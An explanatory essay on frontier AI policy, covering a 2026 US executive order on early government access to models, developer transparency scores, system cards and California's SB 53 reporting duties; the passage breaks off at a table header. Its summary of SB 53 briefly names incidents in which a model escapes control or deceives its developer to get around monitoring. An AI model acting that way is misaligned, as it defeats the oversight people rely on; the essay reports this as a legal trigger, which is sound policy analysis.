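# Independent Evidence Before Controls on Frontier AI, and the Objection That Reporting Harms Competitiveness

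## The dispute and the 2026 executive order that shows it

Executive Order 14409, which US President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to voluntarily give the federal government early access to their frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The order is part of a wider dispute over what a government should know before it regulates such models. Many people who work on AI policy argue that a government should have its own verified facts about how the models behave before deciding how to control them. Others answer that the reporting needed for this burdens the companies and helps foreign rivals, especially China. Trump took the second view on 21 May, when he called off the signing of an earlier draft, but the order he signed twelve days later differed very little from that draft.

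### From draft to signature

Concern about cybersecurity, especially in banking, led to the order. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Such models are good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both the people trying to fix them and the people trying to break in. Anthropic had refused to release Mythos publicly over safety fears, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, so few people outside the company had used the model that officials were worried about.

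Shortly before the planned signing, E&E News reported in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* that developers would submit certain models to a voluntary federal review up to 90 days before public release. Under the full draft, which Gizmodo published in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days before they planned to release a model "to other trusted partners". The maximum was therefore 90 days, as E&E News reported, but the period ended when selected outside organisations got the model, which could be well before the public did. Developers could also ask the government whether a model still under development fell under the framework, and could help choose the trusted partners. Gizmodo got the text from someone with knowledge of the negotiations, not from the White House, but it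 matches the later official text almost word for word, which is good reason to trust it.

Trump cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead", according to *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026). He did not say in these remarks how large a loss he feared. A source gave Axios a simpler main reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

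David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", had argued against the draft. According to Politico's reporting, as summarised by Gizmodo, he said that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory. Accounts conflict over who else weighed in. Axios reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk both spoke to Trump between the Wednesday night and the Thursday morning, but Gulf News carried denials from Musk and Meta, who each said the conversation came after the decision. The industry was divided. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order, while according to other reporting, technology companies pushed to cut the window to 14 days.

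The signed order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from the May draft in two important ways. It cuts the access window from 90 days to 30 and adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks with the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models, and who says that he and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for language against licensing. Of these, only the shorter window was new. The draft that Trump refused was already voluntary and confined to frontier models, and it contained, word for word, the clause under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Sacks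 may have won those points earlier, or defended them against officials who wanted a compulsory scheme. But between the refusal and the signature, the only change for developers was that the optional access window became sixty days shorter. Because the draft was voluntary, a company that disliked the 90-day window could already have offered ten days or none.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The administration did not publish the result. In a 9 September letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government early access to frontier systems.

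### Who builds frontier AI, and what only they know

In this debate, a developer is a company that trains frontier models. Few companies can afford the computing power this takes. IBTimes UK reported in *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector* that Democratic leaders on House committees wrote to five developers in October 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI. The leaders asked how the companies secured their systems and whether those systems had done things their designers did not intend. China has its own developers, such as Z.ai, whose models the US government also assesses.

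The committees had to ask because developers hold much of the evidence about their models. Developers test their models during training and again before release, and they choose which results to publish. They also have models that few or no outsiders have used, either because the work is unfinished or because, as with Mythos, the company has decided against a public release. When a system escapes its limits or attacks something it should not, the fullest record is usually in the developer's logs. Safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. If a model refuses to help a user with a cyberattack, the user learns that one safeguard worked once, but not how often it fails or what the model would do with its safeguards switched off.

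Governments already have some access to frontier models. The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, but its assessments still appear under the old abbreviation. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and Axios reported in May that the leading frontier models already went through its tests. It is less clear how much those tests revealed. An anonymous former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" and "self-explanation" from the companies about what a model would do. This is one person's account, though that person thought the government was now ready to test for itself.

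People who want better facts tend to speak of an evidence base, meaning the recorded facts about AI systems' abilities, failures and safeguards that policymakers can use. They want at least part of it to be independent, meaning produced or checked by someone who is not under the developer's control and is allowed to report unwelcome results. A federal tester working under the June order would not be under the developer's control. But it is doubtful that the tester could report unwelcome results, because access comes with nondisclosure requirements and a developer that expects such results can decline to take part.

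### Reporting requirements and controls

A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give information to a government or the public, but it does not limit what a developer may build or release. A control, such as a licence, limits or sets conditions on what a developer may build, release or sell.

President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report safety test results to the government. The Biden White House held that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The European Union's AI Act likewise requires developers of the most powerful models to conduct safety tests and report incidents. Trump's June 2026 order imposes neither a reporting requirement nor a control on developers. Before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would postpone the question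 of what would follow from a bad result, and the signed order leaves it unresolved.

Yet the dispute over the draft was largely about controls. Sacks had two concerns, which deserve separate answers. According to a Politico story relayed by Fortune (2026), he told Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and slow the release of new models. He also worried that a later administration could easily make the vetting compulsory.

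The de facto licence argument is that a developer might feel unable to release a model while officials were still examining it, even if the text allowed release. That could well happen, particularly to companies that sell to the government, and a shorter window does reduce the harm. Reporting duties and controls can also overlap. A duty to hand over test results takes staff time, but a duty to hand over a model and then wait 30 days before release would delay a product, and to that extent it would be a control.

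The fear of a later mandate is harder to address through the order's wording. The no-licensing clause governs only how officials may read one section of the order, and a future president can replace the whole order. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. But almost any arrangement for gathering facts could become compulsory under a later administration, so anyone who fully accepts this argument has a reason to oppose every kind of fact-gathering, including the voluntary testing that leading models already go through at CAISI.

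The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, as Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, also mixes reporting with controls. It would impose reporting duties and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency, so a member who objects to the suspension power has to vote against the reporting duties as well.

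### The two arguments

The case for independent evidence before controls runs as follows:

1. Developers hold the facts about how frontier models behave.
2. The accounts that developers give of those facts are partial.
3. Outsiders can check them.
4. Checked facts lead to better controls than unchecked ones.

The objection from competitiveness has the same number of steps:

1. Reporting costs developers money, time and secrets.
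2. Those costs slow developers down.
3. Slower developers lose their country its lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of another's.
4. The loss of lead does more harm than the facts do good.

Each conclusion depends on all four of its steps, so a critic can undermine either argument by refuting a single step. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), which is a reason for modesty about both arguments.

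Most of the steps are also matters of degree. Nobody doubts that reporting burdens developers to some extent. A form that takes an employee a week and a review that delays a finished model by three months both satisfy the first step of the objection, but only the review plausibly leads to the third. Developers' accounts can likewise be partial in ways that may or may not change a regulator's decision. Whether reporting harms competitiveness therefore depends largely on the form of reporting.

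A person can accept the first three steps of both arguments. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who used to work on AI policy for a Democratic-led Senate committee, came close to doing so on the day of the cancelled signing. She told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was a "reasonable idea" and that it came at "a potential very large cost to innovation and speed of development". For someone who holds both views, the choice between the arguments depends on the fourth step of the objection, which compares how much a given duty would reduce the lead with how much it would improve the resulting controls.

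Neither Trump nor Sacks is known to have offered such a comparison in May. Sacks made a broader claim on X, in a post quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), that "unnecessary regulation" was the biggest threat to American innovation. Few people would defend unnecessary regulation, so the post leaves open whether 90 days of optional access was an example of it. His more specific point, that companies already cooperate, weakens the case for a new framework, because the government may already be getting the facts it would ask for. But it also weakens the objection, because American developers were submitting models to CAISI during the same months in which, according to Trump, they were leading China and everybody else.

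### The position in December 2026

No federal statute yet settles the matter. In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, and its main measures are safety assessments by internal and external auditors, the Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and has kept to the argument he made in May. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser", he told technology executives in September, in a recording that McQue (2026) uses in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

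Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act is the bill that bears most directly on reporting. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) described it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a measure for audits and transparency reports. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, wrote it with Democrat Lori Trahan, who is now reworking it and may go ahead without him. Other proposals go much further, up to a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

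The largest unresolved dispute among lawmakers is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have followed it. A federal law that overrode these state laws could therefore leave the government with less information. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), thinks broad preemption is unlikely because Democrats have generally treated federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan's new version would reportedly displace only state laws less strict than it is.

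Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. On Lau and colleagues' figures, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, with no defections of their own. That is a lot, even with more than two dozen House members from both parties in a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Ed Mills, head of policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, nevertheless told IBTimes UK that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", and said Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to budget or defence bills that have to pass.

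## Why developers' own accounts are thought too weak a basis for controls

Congress will have to base any controls on information about what frontier models can do, and most of that information now comes from the companies that build them. People who want independent evidence argue that a government relying on the companies' accounts learns too little and gets too flattering a picture, though most do not accuse developers of lying. They argue that controls based on those accounts will be poorly targeted and easy to attack.

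Evidence for a rule should be credible, so that people who dislike the conclusion still have a reason to believe it, and actionable, meaning it bears on a choice a government could make. A measured failure rate for a new model's safeguards is both if others could repeat the method. The developer's assurance that the model is safe may be true, but it doesn't give skeptics a reason to believe it or help a government choose what to do.

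Fields differ over what counts as credible evidence. Medicine relies on randomised trials, while economic policy also uses models and forecasts. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the science of testing AI is too young for the medical standard. They accept many kinds of systematic analysis, including simulations and comparisons with other industries. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI safety.

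### What a government cannot see

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early case for reporting to government in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Three of the ten authors had ties to Google DeepMind, so the idea did not come only from the industry's critics. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials cannot choose sensible aims for regulation without knowing how developers design and use the technology. They add that government is best placed to deal with some risks. For example, if a developer reports that a model has new biological abilities, national security specialists can propose further tests that the company might not think of.

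Kolt and colleagues propose sorting information by who should receive it. Facts about how a developer builds its models, such as the training data, the hardware and the next planned training run, would go only to government. Test results, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to those developers that file reports themselves. Rivals would therefore learn about dangers without learning how to copy the model, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a method for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

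OpenAI has since confirmed that the gap exists. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law, OpenAI writes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up the development of AI. OpenAI already gives its models to CAISI for testing before release, but testing a finished model reveals little about how a company uses its models internally. Researchers outside government see even less. Most developers withhold their training code and let outsiders use the model only through a controlled connection, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Outside teams therefore struggle to test a model under conditions that its developer did not choose.

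One example from Kolt and colleagues is less persuasive. They say regulators have often been caught off guard, and cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which ignored general-purpose models altogether. But OpenAI had publicly described GPT-3, a well-known general-purpose model, in 2020, a year before the European Commission published its first draft. The drafters could have read about it, so their problem was more a lack of foresight than a lack of reports.

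A report to government is still the developer's own account. Kolt and colleagues list inaccurate or incomplete reporting, whether deliberate or not, among the obstacles to their scheme, and suggest legal penalties and approved auditors as remedies. The government's limited information is therefore a good argument for requiring reports, but the argument for independent evidence also requires a reason to doubt what developers choose to report.

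### Selection, tobacco and oil

Developers gain when their models look capable and safe, and they decide how hard to try to break their own safeguards. A company that tried ten ways of getting past a safeguard and described only the eight that failed would have written nothing false, but its readers would badly overrate the safeguard.

Bommasani and colleagues support this point with two histories. By the mid-1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. But the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and supported research bodies that would call for more study. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a single line on cigarette packets, which said that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies' documents became public largely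 through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The second history concerns fossil fuels. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's researchers later modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risks of burning more fossil fuel, six months after an engineer warned its internal task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

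The California Report on Frontier AI Policy draws the rule "trust but verify" from these cases. Under this rule, a government should use what developers know, since nobody knows the models better, but it should also make sure that somebody else can check their claims. The report calls for developers to publish more, and for legal protection for employees who raise concerns and outside researchers who test models in good faith.

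Bommasani and colleagues say that their comparison is not meant to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, or that AI will follow the same course. People who quote the comparison often leave out this caveat. Many AI companies have called for transparency and have published safety frameworks, which set out the test results that would make the company take further precautions. Bommasani and colleagues say it is too early to know whether the companies will follow these frameworks.

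The comparison has another weakness, which matters more for policy. Good independent evidence existed early in both the tobacco and oil cases. Academics had published the link between smoking and cancer more than a decade before the weak warning of 1966, and oil companies' private forecasts agreed with those of university scientists. Governments mainly lacked the will to act on facts that industry was disputing. This is a reason to doubt that verified facts alone will produce good controls.

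Anyone could study smokers or measure carbon dioxide without a company's permission, but outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer allows it. The kind of outside research that eventually contradicted the tobacco companies' claims might therefore never begin.

### How much developers disclose

None of this history proves that AI developers are selective in what they disclose. The most systematic evidence on their disclosures is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of companies by academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. (Foundation models, which include frontier models, are general-purpose models on which other products are built.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators, each covering whether a company discloses a particular fact, such as the computing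 power behind its main model or the names of outside testers. The researchers approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on themselves, and for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents.

The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

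| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Own reports for seven, public documents for six | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, though the drop still makes headlines, as in Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges, and added companies, such as xAI, that disclose very little. The fall was also uneven among companies scored in both years. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, but Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer. Mistral did not submit a report for 2025, which may explain part of its loss, since companies that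 submit one tend to score considerably higher. Some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it withheld both figures.

The total score is of limited use for designing controls because it also counts disclosures about things like water use and the company's organisation chart. A developer could score poorly overall and still be open about its weapons-related tests. The findings on testing are more useful. According to Wan and colleagues, companies tend to publish their test results but usually say too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. If the training data included the test questions, the model may be reproducing memorised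 answers, which makes it look more capable than it is. Overlap could also make a safeguard look more reliable than it is, if the model has learned to refuse the test's requests but not similar ones.

Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and Alexander Wan worked on both the index and the California report, whose case for transparency relies on the index's 2024 edition to show that the industry is opaque. The two works should therefore not count as separate confirmations, but the overlap is no reason to reject the index's scoring, which is open to inspection.

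In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, reached a harsher verdict, giving no company more than a C+ for safety, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. The grades depend heavily on the judgement of an organisation with a position to defend. The finding about commitments deserves more weight, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's published policy.

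### The reply from long system cards

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to how much they already publish. A developer issues a system card or model card alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and known dangers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers and lists the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

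Developers publish some unwelcome news about their own models in the cards. Bommasani and colleagues relied largely on developers' own documents to show that the risks had grown since late 2024. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that one of its Gemini models had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

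Developers also have commercial reasons to be candid. Businesses want to know what they are buying, and the three highest scorers in the 2025 index all sell mainly to other businesses. Publishing sound safety practices can also help a company in a later lawsuit. But these incentives seem to produce only moderate openness. Wan and colleagues scored five large developers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one. Customers also mostly pay for information about risks to themselves. A bank will ask what happens to its data, but it has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, which is what a government most needs to know.

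Length is also a poor guide to quality. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for reporting AI tests, warns that a complete document may describe a weak test, and that developers may present its completeness as proof of rigour, a practice commonly called "safetywashing". *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that over 90% covered technical matters such as the model's architecture, while safety testing was often mentioned but rarely described in depth. Most models on that site are far from the frontier, so the result does not directly apply to the largest developers. Even *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which argues for greater use of model cards in governance, accepts that developers have incentives to disclose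 selectively, and suggests outside audits as a supplement.

The reply refutes the crude charge that developers hide whatever is embarrassing. It does much less to show that a control could rest on their documents, because a control would change their incentives. At present a developer that reports a dangerous ability faces no federal delay or penalty. Its own policy may require it to add safeguards, but it can rewrite that policy. If a law held up the release of any model with that ability, reporting it in a system card could cost the company months of sales. Kolt and colleagues noted that a legal duty to disclose test results might similarly lead some developers to test less rigorously. Developers' candour in system cards so far is therefore weak evidence of how candid they would be once controls depended on those cards.

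### Too loose or too strict

A control designed without good facts can be too strict or too weak. Suppose a legislator wants to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons. Much dangerous biology is already in textbooks and journals, so the legislator needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. Hypothetically, 5 in every 100 untrained people might be able to carry out some hazardous laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 6 in 100 if they also had a frontier model. The model would then add one person in 100, and banning it would leave five-sixths of the danger in place. If the figure with the model were 40 in 100, a warning label would be far too weak.

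Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their decisions on marginal risk, but concede that little is known about it for the gravest dangers. They describe the evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of human control over AI as growing but unclear, and report that some experts expect large-scale harm within months while others don't expect it for decades.

A government should not take a developer's figure for marginal risk on trust, for example, because it depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A developer that wanted a low figure could compare its new model with last year's model instead of with a search engine. Each year's increase would then look small, even if the total since 2022 were very large. An official would need to see the comparison, not just the conclusion, to notice this. A proper measurement may also require a version of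 the model with its safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply, to find out what a user who got past them could do.

The historical evidence for this part of the argument is one-sided. The California report's three main case studies, on tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet's poor security, all concern controls that came too late or were too weak. They offer little evidence about controls that come too early or are too strict, although the report does warn against burdensome requirements that protect established companies from smaller ones.

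Independent evidence could also weaken the case for controls. If independent tests found that frontier models add almost nothing to the danger from search engines, that would be a much better argument against a licensing scheme than a developer's assurance. An opponent of regulation such as David Sacks therefore has his own reason to want the tests done, if he expects reassuring results and trusts officials to respond to them. His fear of a later mandate suggests that he lacks at least that trust. Whether governments should wait for such results before acting is a separate dispute, which depends on how much harm delay would cause.

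### Facts that both parties can inspect

Supporters also hope that shared facts would make AI rules harder to dismiss as partisan. One model is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 96 experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, and they recorded both where they agreed and where they disagreed. Legislators from either party can cite such a report without adopting their opponents' talking points.

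This is probably the weakest part of the case. Climate science has had large international reports of the same kind for decades, yet climate policy remains one of the most partisan subjects in American politics. Even when evidence does change opinion, it can take a long time. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1984 poll in which 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Still, shared facts narrow the range of respectable disagreement. Once two parties accept the same failure rate for a safeguard, their disagreement about that rate is limited to whether it is tolerable.

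The hope also requires that all sides can see the facts, but the supporters disagree about how much to publish. Kolt and colleagues would keep the most sensitive material inside government, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because a description of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. The California report argues that policy should often favour publication, because journalists, academics and members of the public are frequently the first to notice harm. Each side has a point, but a finding that only officials have read can do little to persuade the other party's voters. The framework under Trump's June order has exactly this problem, because it is unpublished.

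### Who accepts the case, and what they would gain

The case now has supporters well beyond academia, including California's legislature, which wrote it into SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces a passage in which the legislature credits the major developers with voluntarily publishing safety frameworks but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The legislature concludes that reporting must be mandatory and standardised. Such a requirement lets a state learn about the industry without yet deciding what the industry may build.

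OpenAI has gone a long way towards accepting that developers' own accounts are too weak a basis for controls. Its blueprint, dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order, argues that democratic governments, not private companies, must set the rules, and that they need reliable information to do so. It asks Congress to require incident reports and yearly outside audits. It also proposes that the most capable models be required to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. These are real concessions, since all of them would cost OpenAI money and expose it to criticism.

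OpenAI would also gain a good deal. It wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, which would leave it with one set of rules instead of several. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies that already work with CAISI and leave smaller and foreign competitors to catch up. Researchers and auditors stand to gain too. The California proposals would give academics more data and legal protection for their tests, and OpenAI's would create paying customers for auditors and grants for university centres that assess models.

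Such interests help explain which version of the argument each party prefers, though they do not make the argument wrong. In OpenAI's version, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. That would give the public more independent evidence than it has now. But if CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The value of the evaluation would depend heavily on CAISI's budget, and Congress could weaken it by cutting that budget, without repealing any law.

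## Reports that developers file

A law can specify what a developer's report must cover, when it is due and who receives it, but it cannot make the report independent. It can also punish a developer that lies or fails to report. How much a government learns depends on details such as what triggers a report, who judges whether an event meets the trigger, and whether the recipient can act on the report. California's SB 53 is a useful example because it requires developers to report on their safety plans, new models, incidents and internal use of models.

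### Safety plans and model documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large developer to publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

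Developers must publish a separate document before or when they release a new or substantially changed model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

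It is easy to tell when these documents are due, since anyone can see that a company has released a model, but judging their content is harder. SB 53 doesn't specify how dangerous a model may become before its developer has to act, so each company sets its own thresholds and the state holds it to them. That gives developers a reason to promise less. The 30-day rule partly addresses this, because a company that weakens its framework has to announce and defend the change. Without such a rule, outsiders have to find the changes themselves, as the Future of Life Institute did.

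Published plans are the form of reporting that lawmakers most readily accept. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found that all nine call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. It also found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. These laws are therefore easy to comply with, but much of what they require was already public.

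The fine for breaking any of these rules is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year. The maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so the embarrassment of a public lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

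### Incident reports

Some harms appear only once people are using a model, however good the developer's plan was. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended adverse event reporting in their California report. A public body would collect reports of harm from AI, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. They added that existing regulators could deal with some of the reported problems, while others would reveal gaps in the law.

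SB 53 requires incident reports, but with a narrow trigger. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

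A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes control. Oddly, this means that if someone, even a foreign government, stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California unless somebody got hurt.

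The developer judges whether an event fits the definition. If it does, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. On the reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer can send a fuller version later.

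The office must review each report a developer sends. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised summary. SB 53 does not require the office to investigate an incident, and it gives the office no power to order repairs.

A large developer that fails to report an incident risks the same $1 million fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fine doesn't apply to them. California also needs a way to find out about incidents that developers don't report. Members of the public may file reports, though the office doesn't have to read them. SB 53 also protects employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.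 The California Legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

### Reports on work inside the company

A government won't learn much from incident reports about a model that is working as intended inside the company that built it. SB 53 deals with this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the same analysis for the California Legislature, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

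The summaries are about danger, so developers need not state in them how much of their research their own models now do. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October that Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group behind the September letter to Trump, had proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This would address the "limited visibility" that OpenAI described in its own blueprint for federal law.

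The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make developers report evidence that a model can independently speed up the development of more powerful systems, according to his announcement in the Gladewater Mirror. The Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious findings, including evidence that a model can improve itself, within 48 hours.

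Moran's approach suits a sudden discovery, but automation of research is more likely to be gradual. If models do slightly more of the work each month, there may never be a day when the developer discovers anything. A regular report works better in that case because it is due whether or not anything striking has happened.

It is hard to decide what a regular report should measure. The share of code that models write is easy to count, but it shows little about who chose the experiments. The share of research decisions that models make is closer to what a government would want to know, but it depends on the company's judgement of what counts as a decision. Without a common definition, one developer might report 30% and another 80% for much the same way of working. The figures might then be more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies.

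### The laws and bills compared

Of the six regimes in the table, only SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other three are House bills, which will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January.

Details of the bills come from Moran's announcement and press reports, and committees could still change the wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Moran. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) outlines the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. Saxena gives no deadline or penalty.

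| Regime and status | What triggers an incident report | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty | Would the Medicare event count? |
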